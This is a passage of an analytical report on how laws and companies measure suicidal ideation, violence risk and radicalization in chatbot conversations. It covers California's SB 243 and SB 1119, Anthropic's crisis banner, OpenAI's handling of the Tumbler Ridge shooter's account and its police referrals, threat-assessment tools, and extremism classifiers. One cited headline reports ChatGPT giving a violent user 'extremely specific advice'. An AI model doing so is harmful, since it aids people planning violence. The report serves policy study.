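The California Legislature's March 2025 version of the bill required operators to report how often they had "detected exhibitions of suicidal ideation by users" and did not mention evidence-based methods. By September, operators only had to count referrals, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), a floor analysis of the amended bill.

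| Version | What operators would count | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| March 28, 2025 | Times they detected ideation; times the chatbot brought it up | Yes |
| July 3, 2025 | The same | Yes, with a public summary |
| September 4, 2025 | Crisis referrals issued | No |
| Enacted October 13, 2025 | Crisis referral notices issued | No |

The bill's sponsors argued for the count as a way to learn how chatbots affect people. In a letter to other lawmakers, Senator Padilla's office (2025) described the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. In a press release, the office promised yearly reporting on "the connection between chatbot use and suicidal ideation". The committee's staff argued that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal ideation, so they probably already knew how often those systems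 flagged it, and that publishing the numbers would make them more accountable. Audits would ensure that the companies weren't "grading their own homework".

The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics and the state's academy of child psychiatrists backed the bill in July, when it still had the ideation count and the audits. The committee's analysis lists them as supporters but does not quote their reasons. TechNet and its allies said the reports and audits would be costly and do little to reduce risk.

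The two counts differ because a detection is a conclusion about what a user expressed, and a notice is something the operator did. An operator can show a notice to someone who has expressed no suicidal thoughts, such as a student writing about *Romeo and Juliet*. It can also detect possible ideation and have the chatbot ask a question before making a referral. One conversation may produce several notices. Neither count includes people who have suicidal thoughts but never mention them.

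The original count would not have measured how common ideation is, either. An operator with a poor classifier would have detected less ideation and looked safer, which was a good reason for audits. Neither count could show the connection Padilla's office had in mind, because that would require following users over time or comparing them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

An operator can count notices exactly without judging anyone's state of mind, and a report of zero from a large company would suggest that its protocol isn't working. The greater loss for accountability was arguably the other count in the original bill, of how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. An auditor could have checked that number mainly by reading the chatbot's messages. The enacted law requires operators only to describe their protocols for preventing such messages.

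### Anthropic's banner as a test case

Under Anthropic's published protocol, a count of notices can be far from a count of cases of suicidal ideation, because the detection systems also look for people helping someone else and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. The passage on when the banner appears mentions users' own thoughts and fiction but not worried friends, who presumably see it too, since the systems are meant to find moments when support resources would help. The count also includes notices for self-harm without any wish to die.

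Anthropic's protocol lists in-house expertise, outside partners, evidence-based frameworks and industry best practices under the heading "Evidence-based Methods", without naming a measuring instrument or giving an error rate. It comes closest to measurement in its procedures for concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as a report from another user, where it mentions evidence-based methods for evaluating how specific and imminent a suicide risk is. In December 2025, Anthropic published test results for Claude's replies, but not for the classifier. Opus 4.5, then its newest model, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk and in 86% of longer scenarios.

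A wide trigger makes sense for a banner that shows a crisis hotline number. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, notes that search engines have offered crisis numbers for more than a decade. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Users may also lie about why they are asking. The primer describes the writer Django Ellenhorn, who was actively suicidal when he told a chatbot that he was a student asking about poisoning for research. A classifier that excluded research and fiction could have missed him. A person worried about her brother may need the hotline number as much as he does, even though she isn't suicidal herself.

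This argument depends on the action being mild. Saltz and Leibowicz note that giving someone a crisis number isn't a safety plan, and that ending the conversation can amount to abandoning a person in crisis. They describe a policy for Google's Gemini under which the model responds to a prompt with a high probability of self-harm or suicide by giving crisis resources and doesn't continue the conversation. A trigger as broad as Anthropic's would be much harder to defend there, because every novelist whose writing set it off would lose the chatbot's help. A state report would count a notice from either company the same way.

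In an estimate of ideation, counting the novelist and the worried sister is an error. A narrower trigger will miss people, but analysts can correct the estimate for missed cases if they know the error rates, as with OpenAI's estimates. That correction doesn't help a person who never saw the hotline number. The sensible solution is for a company to use a wide trigger for the banner and to estimate ideation separately, by having trained people apply a stricter codebook to a sample of conversations.

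### Two operators with identical users

Suppose two operators each host 10 million conversations a year, with the same mix of users and topics. Operator A shows a notice only when its classifier flags the user as personally suicidal. Operator B uses a wide trigger like Anthropic's. Each shows at most one notice per conversation. All figures are invented.

| Type of conversation | Conversations | Notices from A | Notices from B |
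|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses suicidal ideation | 10,000 | 7,000 | 9,500 |
| User is worried about someone else | 15,000 | 300 | 13,500 |
| Fiction about suicide or self-harm | 60,000 | 600 | 54,000 |
| Everything else | 9,915,000 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 8,000 | 80,000 |

B reports ten times as many notices as A, although the true number of conversations with suicidal ideation is 10,000 for both. A's total is 20% below the true number, and B's is eight times the true number. A journalist who read the state's website might conclude that B's chatbot attracts or creates ten times as many suicidal users.

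B's system is better at offering help. It reaches 95% of the conversations in which a user expresses ideation, compared with 70% for A, and it also reaches nearly all the worried friends. But only 12% of its notices go to people who have expressed ideation, compared with 88% of A's. If B's managers adopted A's trigger to avoid bad headlines, the reported number would fall by 90%, and 2,500 conversations with suicidal users would no longer produce a notice.

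Counting notices by message rather than by conversation could widen the gap. If B showed a new notice for every flagged message, and each flagged conversation had four such messages, B would report 320,000 notices, 40 times as many as A. Chatbots also recommend hotlines in their own replies, and SB 243 doesn't make clear whether those count as notices. This would matter a great deal for the mental-health chatbot Ash, whose conversational model usually gave crisis resources when the classifier missed a case.

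If each operator published its trigger next to its total, readers would at least know not to compare totals based on different triggers. To convert one total into another, they would also need the error rates and the number of conversations of each type.

### What other states require

Nearly a dozen states have enacted laws that require companion chatbots to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer users to crisis resources, according to *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson's 2026 analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Several of the laws use the phrase "evidence-based methods". The wording of the laws enacted in Connecticut, Oregon and New York assigns the burden differently.

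| Law | Key wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | "evidence-based methods" | Measuring suicidal ideation |
| Connecticut SB 5 | "clinical best practices and expertise" | Responding to users who express ideation or self-harm |
| Oregon SB 1546 | "intent" | What operators have to detect, in addition to ideation |
| New York S-3008C | "reasonable efforts" | Detecting and addressing self-harm |

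Connecticut's standard is probably the easiest to make specific, because clinicians have written extensively about how to respond to a suicidal person, and a good response doesn't require an exact label. Hanson, though, considers it at least as ambiguous as California's. Oregon's is harder to satisfy, because people often don't state their intent until someone asks. New York's wording concerns the operator's effort, so a company could comply with a mediocre classifier if it had reasonably tried to build a better one.

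California added a second law in September 2026. Its text, on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 1119* (2026), is named "Adam's Law" and leaves SB 243's reporting section unchanged. Most of its new duties concern children and begin in July 2027. If an operator determines that there is "a credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that operators will have to alert parents, but the text doesn't require this if they provide the crisis-line connection.

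The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes an earlier, stricter draft from June that required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours if the account showed "a substantial risk" of harm to the child. That threshold would have covered many more conversations, even with no change in the classifier or the children using it.

SB 1119 applies clinical definitions to the chatbot's behavior but not to what the user expresses. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to engage in self-harm, suicidal ideation or disordered eating, "as defined by widely adopted clinical standards or guidelines". The law also brings back outside audits for child safety, starting in 2029, with smaller companies exempt until 2032. Auditors must document how operators tested their protections, which could include evidence about classifiers,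 but the public will see only a high-level summary.

### Inferred health data and the labels that validation needs

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) mainly criticizes California's wording as uncertain, because developers must work out for themselves which signs in a conversation matter and which methods qualify. Hanson also wrote that the organization knew of no scalable and highly accurate way to predict a person's intent to attempt suicide outside strict clinical settings. Such prediction is a higher bar than SB 243 sets, because measuring whether someone has suicidal thoughts now doesn't require predicting what they will do.

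Hanson also expects operators to struggle to report accurately, because language models miss passive ideation. But under California's wording, an operator can accurately report how many notices it issued even if its classifier misses half of all cases. That number is misleading only if someone treats it as a count of ideation. Hanson's example of a missed case shows why a definition would help: "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen." A chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. Offering them would have been wise, but the sentence doesn't state a wish to be dead, so it isn't clearly ideation even at the Columbia scale's lowest level.

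The privacy objection is stronger. Labeling someone suicidal is an inference about their health, and Hanson explains that privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut heavily restrict processing such inferences. A wide trigger may have a small advantage here, because recording that a conversation touched on suicide reveals less about the user than recording that the user is suicidal.

The Future of Privacy Forum also warned that operators would probably need to keep chat logs. Validation requires them because someone has to read private conversations and, ideally, interview the people who wrote them. A system can show a banner without keeping logs by scoring a message, adding one to a counter and discarding the score.

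Protecting the privacy of people in clinical records can weaken the evidence. One method under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, removes 18 kinds of identifier from the records. Removing dates, for example, can make it harder to tell a past crisis from a current one. Another method preserves more context by letting an expert certify that the risk of identification is low. But Hanson notes that a capable language model might identify people by their distinctive writing.

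Researchers can ask for consent instead, but people who refuse may differ from those who agree. Hanson points to a Vermont law, H 814, that lets people withdraw consent for the use of sensitive data, and warns that datasets could lack the people most relevant to identifying risk. Existing studies have this limitation. The Ash users had agreed to research, and Anthropic tested Claude on conversations that people had chosen to send through a feedback button. These samples can't show whether a classifier does worse with users who would never let a researcher read what they wrote.

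SB 1119 will create another possible source of labels. An operator must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years once it has alerted a parent or learned that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. If privacy rules allow it, reviewers could use these records to estimate how many alerts were justified. They couldn't estimate sensitivity this way, because the records would include a missed case only if the operator later learned that the child had died or seriously self-harmed.

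## The Tumbler Ridge account and the test of imminent and credible risk

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff read the conversations to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but didn't contact the police. On February 10, 2026, the owner, who was 18, shot and killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, when her name had become public.

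OpenAI explained its decision in a February 26 letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that it "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold" for telling the police. She added that OpenAI had since found a second account belonging to the shooter. The choice of unit mattered here as well, because the company had banned an account when the danger came from the person using it.

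Staff had disagreed about the flag. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante) reports that some employees saw a potential for real-world violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that several lawsuits claim OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia sued the company in California in September 2026, and *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that its filing also alleges that the review team recommended a referral and managers refused. No court has tested these claims.

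The automated system flagged the account, so the dispute is about how people responded. If the lawsuits are right, the reviewers thought a referral was justified and managers overruled them. If the reviewers instead disagreed with each other, the test may have been worded too loosely for trained people to apply consistently.

### Likely relatives of the test

Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's April 2026 policy names a source for the test of imminent and credible risk. Any link between this test and older ones is therefore an inference, although the older tests use similar words for similar decisions.

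The test of imminent and credible risk is probably related to the therapist's duty to protect. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers held him briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence.

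California's legislature narrowed this duty in 1985, making therapists liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The statute doesn't require the danger to be imminent. A Canadian test is closer to OpenAI's wording. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada considered when a psychiatrist working for a defense lawyer could reveal what the accused had said. The court asked whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be death or serious injury, and whether the danger was imminent.

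O'Leary's letter mentions target, means and timing. These details probably come from threat assessment, the work of judging whether a particular person is likely to attack someone. In 2000 the FBI published a guide on school shootings that ranked threats by how direct, specific and plausible they were. Its example of a high-level threat named a victim, a time and a weapon.

Assessors have long known that many attackers never threaten their targets directly. The US Secret Service and Department of Education studied 37 school attacks and reported in 2002 that only 17% of the attackers had done so. In about four fifths of the attacks, however, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning an attack. Assessors therefore look for warning behaviors, patterns of conduct that may show a growing risk. The psychologist J. Reid Meloy and his colleagues described eight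 of them in 2012.

| Warning behavior | What assessors mean by it | What a chat log could show |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack | Questions and plans, but not purchases or visits |
| Fixation | Growing preoccupation with a person or cause, usually while work or relationships suffer | The preoccupation, but often not the decline |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or as the heir to earlier attackers | Admiring talk about attackers |
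| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the intended attack | Only what the user mentions |
| Energy burst | A rise in activity related to the target | More frequent messages |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about an intention to harm | The statement, if a chatbot counts as a third party |
| Last resort | Desperation and a belief that violence is the only way out | Statements of despair or urgency |
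| Directly communicated threat | A threat made to the target or to the police | A draft, perhaps |

Leakage is the most obvious warning sign for a classifier to detect, but the evidence about it comes mostly from what attackers told people they knew. Telling a friend is risky because the friend may report it. Typing the same thing to a chatbot feels more private, so idle fantasies are probably much more common there, which would make each one weaker evidence of an attack.

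The criminal law of threats fits chatbot conversations less well, because it concerns words that reach other people. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state must show at least that a speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. A chatbot user may not expect any person to read the words, and someone planning an attack has good reason not to threaten the victims. A violent message to a chatbot may therefore not be a threat in law, whether or not it is a sign of danger.

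### What an assessor can ask

Professional assessors of violence risk often use structured professional judgment, in which a trained assessor weighs listed risk factors using interviews and records, without totaling them and applying a cut-off. It was a response to problems with two older approaches. Clinicians who relied on unaided judgment each considered different things, and actuarial tools, which added up fixed items, could miss whatever was unusual about a case.

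The HCR-20, a widely used guide of this kind, lists 20 factors covering the person's history, current mental state and future circumstances. The assessor gathers information and decides which factors are present and which of them matter for this person. She then explains why the person might become violent and describes plausible scenarios, including who the victim would be and how soon it could happen. She uses these to plan supervision, treatment or the protection of victims, and only then gives an opinion on how urgent the case is. A single factor, such as a recent gun purchase by a man who has just described whom he wants to shoot, can outweigh all the others.

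Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, writes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that threat assessments draw on intent, capability and inclination, and on facts such as a person's psychiatric or criminal history and access to weapons. OpenAI had only the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations. Diab notes that police had made several mental-health calls to her home and that she had been in hospital involuntarily more than once. Police had also seized firearms from the household, but the lawful owner successfully petitioned to get them back.

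A test that looks for a target, means and timing works best when the assessor can ask about them. Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I keep picturing all of them scared of me for once."

| Detail | What an assessor would ask or check | What the message leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who are "they", and how often does the person see them? | Classmates, coworkers or characters in a story |
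| Means | Is there a weapon at home, and who can get to it? | Everything |
| Timing | Is anything coming up, such as a court date or the first day back at school? | Whether the person has thought about a date at all |

A chat log may lack any mention of a target only because nobody asked the user about one. A reviewer who counts missing details as evidence of low risk is treating unasked questions as if the user had answered no. In an interview, a person who denies having a target has at least answered the question, even if the answer is a lie.

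A chatbot could ask these questions itself, and sometimes should, if only to find out whether the user is writing fiction. But the user's answer to a question about guns at home could become evidence for the police, and the user might think the conversation was private. Therapists commonly explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment. A chatbot that asked about weapons without a similar explanation would get more information at first, but users would probably learn to tell it less.

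### Revised criteria that don't require a target, means or timing

O'Leary wrote that mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts had helped OpenAI revise its criteria. Reviewers can now refer a case that may pose a risk of imminent violence even if the user has not discussed the target, means or timing. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

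The change removes a weakness, because people who are preparing an attack have no particular reason to tell a chatbot all three details. In Messick's terms, the old test underrepresented the construct. But the new test also shifts the judgment away from what the text contains. O'Leary described the June 2025 decision as a failure to find "planning", whereas OpenAI's April 2026 policy refers to an imminent and credible "risk". A reviewer can point to messages in which someone makes a plan, but judging risk requires a forecast about a person. Without the three details, the reviewer has to base that forecast on such things as tone, repetition and apparent despair, which could also reflect a user's dialect, dark humor or taste in fiction.

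Under the April policy, reviewers look beyond a single message to the surrounding conversation and to patterns of behavior over time. If a case shows signs of potentially serious harm, staff investigate further and assess the level of risk using "structured criteria", with outside experts advising on difficult cases. This looks like structured professional judgment, and the experts may well have suggested the approach, but OpenAI hasn't published the criteria. The policy also doesn't mention interviews with the user or access to police and medical records. Without those, a list of risk factors can make reviewers more consistent, but they will still lack much of the information they need to assess those factors.

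OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today is weak evidence that the new criteria work, because the company already knew about the shooting when it said this. A better test would mix the June 2025 conversations with those from several hundred other accounts banned for violence, and give them all to reviewers who don't know what any of the users did later. The new criteria would look useful if the reviewers referred the shooter's account and 20 others, but if they referred 300 others along with hers, they might only have become more cautious.

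O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, so it apparently began before the shooting. New criteria affect old flags only if someone reviews those flags again. According to Diab, OpenAI assured Solomon in early March that it would reconsider past cases under the new protocols.

### Police referrals and conversations that end automatically

OpenAI gave its first figure for police referrals under the new policy on October 30, 2026, in a post titled *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. It reported more than 200 referrals between July and September. If ChatGPT still had about 900 million weekly users, as OpenAI said in February, that is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users. OpenAI wrote that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals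 in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI didn't report how many led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. Without the earlier figures, readers can't tell whether referrals have risen or fallen since the criteria changed.

OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a Brazilian farmer, aged 36, who allegedly talked with ChatGPT for two months about how he would kill his son, who was eight, and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began in June, so his case can't be one of the 200 referrals from the third quarter.

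The Brazilian case involves an identifiable victim, so it would be easier to refer under the older tests than a case in which a user describes violence in general. But the farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the missing replies could affect how investigators judge his intent. They could show that ChatGPT had proposed a piece of fiction, or that it had repeatedly urged him to get help and he had refused.

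The October post also announced an action that doesn't involve the police. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. After several such endings, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking.

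OpenAI probably borrowed "fixating" from threat assessment, since it says it is working with violence prevention experts, but the word's meaning seems to have changed. Meloy defines fixation as a growing preoccupation with a person or a cause, and assessors look for harm to the fixated person's work or relationships. OpenAI's phrase also covers a preoccupation with violence itself, which could describe a historian of genocide, a horror writer or a student who survived a shooting and can't stop thinking about it. The phrase doesn't mention a decline in the user's life, which a chatbot often couldn't detect. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI's post also leaves "warning signs" undefined, although such signs will make ChatGPT more cautious about sharing information that could be misused.

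A broad definition is easier to defend as grounds for ending a conversation than for calling the police, and ending the conversation can stop a chatbot from feeding an obsession. But even when the flag is correct, an angry person loses a chance to be talked down, and reviewers lose information about whether the danger is growing. O'Leary had promised more emphasis on de-escalation in the letter. OpenAI could test whether ending the chat calms people or drives them elsewhere, and it would need to test this separately for people who intend violence and people who are only preoccupied by it.

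### Arguments over a lower threshold

British Columbia argues for earlier referral in its lawsuit, claiming that "[o]ne telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Giansante argues that companies shouldn't set their own thresholds when lives are at stake. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and she notes that health professionals also have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat. An AI company that decides not to report faces no comparable legal consequence.

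Diab replies that chatbot companies differ from banks or doctors because they have to predict behavior from language, and people use chatbots to write crime novels, act out video games and vent. He expects that companies with a legal duty to report would report ambiguous conversations to avoid liability, leaving the police to work out which ones matter. People might also stop discussing difficult feelings with a chatbot if they thought it could lead to a police report.

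The 200 referrals OpenAI made in a quarter don't suggest that it is overwhelming the police, since that number is small even if most were mistaken. But Diab is concerned about what companies would do under a legal duty, and we can't infer that from the current figure. California's law on therapists shows that a legal duty can have a high threshold, and a company with no duty can choose a low one, so lawmakers have to decide separately whether to impose a duty and how high to set the threshold.

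Lowering the threshold also usually adds weaker cases than the ones a company already refers. To use invented numbers, suppose 20 of 200 referrals involve people preparing an attack, and a lower threshold produces 1,000 referrals, 30 of which involve such people. Ten of the 800 additional referrals, or one in 80, involve someone preparing an attack, compared with one in ten before. That might still be worth it to prevent mass killings, but it depends on what the police do to the other 790 people, which could range from a phone call from a trained officer to 54 days in custody.

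Human reviewers can also be too slow. The summary of Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review. A reviewer who correctly judges that a danger is imminent may still be too late if the conversation has waited in a queue for a week. If a company lowers its threshold for review without hiring more reviewers, it could flag more dangerous users but reach fewer of them in time.

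Diab's strongest argument against a company predicting violence is that the company lacks context, but that is also a reason to share some cases with people who have it. Someone who had both the Tumbler Ridge conversations and the police's information might have judged the risk differently, though it is far from certain that they would have prevented the attack. Police had already been involved with the household, and in the Tarasoff case the campus police released the man despite the psychologist's warning.

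An independent body could assess cases before they reach the police. Diab discusses a "digital safety commission" staffed by threat assessors and modeled partly on Canada's agency for suspicious bank transactions. Giansante describes talks between Solomon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Diab grants that a commission could reduce overreporting but objects that it would still depend on companies scanning private conversations and work from fragments. Access to police or medical records would reduce the second problem, but it would give a government body sensitive information about many people who had done nothing wrong. The case for a lower threshold seems better for referrals to trained assessors with limited access to records than for direct referrals to the police. Nobody has yet published evidence that either kind of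 referral prevents attacks.

### What one known attack can show about error rates

The Tumbler Ridge case is easy to mistake for a measurement of how well OpenAI's process works. A proper measurement needs four groups.

| | Person was preparing an attack | Person was not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI told the police | An unknown share of referrals | The remaining referrals |
| OpenAI didn't tell the police | At least one person, known because she attacked | Nearly all other users |

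Sensitivity is calculated from the left column, and the shooting adds one case to its lower cell. It shows that the process can miss an attacker, but not how often, because a process that catches 95 of every 100 attackers would still miss five, and any one of those misses would look the same in the news. The case provides no information about specificity, which is calculated from the right column. The number of referrals doesn't help much either, since OpenAI hasn't said how many were justified.

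Hindsight makes the missed case look clearer than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. A Mother Jones reporter published some of the Tumbler Ridge conversations in September 2026. Dupré (2026) writes in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* that the investigation found months of ideation about mass violence. The conversations may well have justified a police referral, but to judge that fairly, a reader would also need to see conversations of similar length and content from people who never hurt anyone.

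The Secret Service study has the same limitation because it started with attackers. It didn't count the teenagers who talk about violence but never attack anybody, and there may be thousands of them for each attacker.

Estimating sensitivity would require working backward from many attacks. After each one, investigators could check whether the attacker used ChatGPT, whether any messages gave signs of violence, whether the classifier flagged them and what the reviewers decided. They would also have to include cases in which police stopped someone before an attack, or the sample would leave out OpenAI's successes. Such a sample would grow slowly, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If OpenAI had referred eight of ten people who were preparing attacks, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 44% to 97%.

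Measuring false alarms would require following up each referral. A threat assessor would use interviews and records to judge whether the person had an intention to attack, a plan or access to weapons. This would be a better reference standard than whether an attack followed, since the police may have prevented one. The assessor should not be told how high OpenAI had rated the risk. Assessors would also need to examine a random sample of flagged accounts that OpenAI didn't refer, and ideally some that the classifier never flagged. Otherwise, nobody would find the dangerous people who were missed and hadn't yet attacked.

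OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one that covers the second half of 2026. It has promised anonymized examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of chats it ends. The most useful data would be the outcome of every referral, including those in which the police found nothing, because a selection of foiled plots would have the same problem as the Tumbler Ridge case.

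## Radicalization: from assessing a person to labeling a text

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to accept or support violence for a political or religious cause, usually over months or years. A classifier for radical content typically receives one short text, so its label can describe at most one moment in that process.

### A disputed process and the law of terrorism

Scholars disagree about how radicalization works. The psychologist Bertjan Doosje and his colleagues describe three phases, in which a person becomes receptive to radical ideas, joins a group and then acts on its behalf. Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, say that radicalization is often nonlinear and may never lead a person to support violence. They use "violent extremism" only for a possible outcome of radicalization,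 but note that researchers and governments often use "radicalization" and "violent extremism" interchangeably, sometimes for political reasons.

It is also unclear which ideas count as radical. The Anti-Defamation League, an American civil rights organization, uses "extremism" for beliefs far outside what society broadly accepts. *Down the Rabbit Hole* (Govers, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) points out that this definition could include a peaceful civil rights movement.

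Terrorism law mostly avoids this dispute because it concerns acts, purposes and support. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 generally defines terrorism as the use or threat of serious violence, damage or disruption, meant to influence a government or intimidate the public, for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. American law makes it a crime to knowingly give material support to a designated foreign terrorist organization. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that such support can include training and expert advice, but not independent advocacy. Radicalization is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an offense. An arms dealer, for example, can commit one without caring about the cause.

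### VERA-2R, ERG22+ and TRAP-18

Professionals who assess individuals for violent extremism mostly use structured professional judgment. Three of the best-known tools serve different decisions.

| Tool | Main users | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| VERA-2R (Violent Extremism Risk Assessment, Version 2 Revised) | Forensic professionals | How to manage suspected or convicted terrorists and violent extremists |
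| ERG22+ (Extremism Risk Guidance) | Prison and probation staff in England and Wales | What supervision and help a convicted extremist needs |
| TRAP-18 (Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol) | Threat assessors and police | Which possible attackers, especially lone ones, need urgent attention |

Assessors use police, court and prison records, and interviews when they can get them. TRAP-18 combines Meloy's eight warning behaviors, including fixation, with ten longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance or dependence on an online community.

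None of the tools is meant for screening the public. A 2016 review, *Terrorism, Radicalisation, Extremism, Authoritarianism and Fundamentalism*, describes the earlier VERA-2 as applicable only to people in an "operational phase" of violent extremism. The questions are written for assessing a person whom somebody already has a reason to worry about.

The evidence for the tools is thin. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues searched for studies published up to the end of 2021 and found 20, including 13 on TRAP-18, two on ERG22+ and one on VERA, which covered five cases. Raters in research settings usually agreed well, with kappas between 0.76 and 0.93, but in one of the two studies with practitioners the kappas ranged from 0.47 to 0.80. *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool* (Duits and Kempes, 2023) found good to excellent agreement overall among trained researchers who read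 the extensive judicial files of about 30 Dutch terrorist offenders, but six of the indicators had low reliability.

TRAP-18 has the strongest validity figure, a pooled correlation of 0.62 between scores and extremist violence (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.77). However, the researchers in all 20 studies already knew who had been violent when they scored people, and most relied on public sources such as news reports. After an attack, journalists write at length about the attacker's warning signs, which probably makes the scores look more predictive than they are.

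None of the studies included adolescents either. *Dealing With Radicalised Youth Offenders* describes a youth justice unit in New South Wales that uses TRAP-18 to supplement its assessments of young people in the community who might become lone attackers. The unit found the tool less useful for managing cases in custody, because TRAP-18 was made for investigations.

Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues consider the tools useful as checklists but advise against basing important security decisions on them alone. The tools are also of limited use for validating a classifier. A classifier's agreement with a TRAP-18 assessment would be convergent evidence, but nobody has yet shown that the assessment itself predicts violence.

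### What detection research measured instead

Most researchers who build radicalization detectors haven't compared them with such assessments. Govers and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, published between 2015 and mid-2021, on detecting extremism, radicalization and politicized hate speech online. They found that researchers rarely distinguished the three, and in practice treated radicalization and extremism as hate speech with a political or organizational affiliation. More than 60% of the studies classified single posts. Only two treated radicalization as a change over time. One followed users from newcomer to influencer, and the other followed whole Reddit communities up to their bans.

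Generic hate speech was the most common target overall, but the studies of radicalization and extremism drew heavily on Islamist material. Five of the eight radicalization studies looked for affiliation with the Islamic State, and ten of the 13 extremism studies covered Islamist movements. Some studies used the Islamic State's magazines as examples of radical text.

A classifier trained this way can score well by learning religious vocabulary, Arabic names and references to the war in Syria. It may then flag an imam who quotes a verse to condemn its misuse, and miss a white supremacist who writes in plain English about "replacement". Adding far-right examples would help with the second error, but the classifier would still be learning which ideological side a text supports, with no examples of a person changing over time.

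Proxy labels were also unreliable. One dataset took its Islamic State supporters from lists compiled by online volunteers, which Twitter said were "wildly inaccurate and full of academics and journalists". Their work requires them to follow and quote extremists. Membership of an extremist forum is not a reliable label either. In a widely used set of posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, human labelers marked 9,507 posts as "non-hate" and only 1,196 as "hate".

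Careful human labeling can also go wrong if the definition is bad. *Detecting Radical Text over Online Media using Deep Learning* (Kaur, Saini and Bansal, 2019) defined radicalization as online activity supporting terrorism in the Indian subcontinent in the name of jihad or Islam. The definition also mentioned "anti-nationalism" against the nation's interests, and the listed signs included abuse of Indian troops and politicians. Two experts labeled 1,274 texts with a kappa of 0.796, which is high for this field. They labeled one text as radical for reporting that a Kashmiri separatist leader blamed India's "military occupation" for the region's miseries, though the excerpt contains no call for violence. The experts may have applied the definition consistently, but a classifier trained on their labels would partly measure opposition to the Indian government.

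### Six levels of radicalization in three languages

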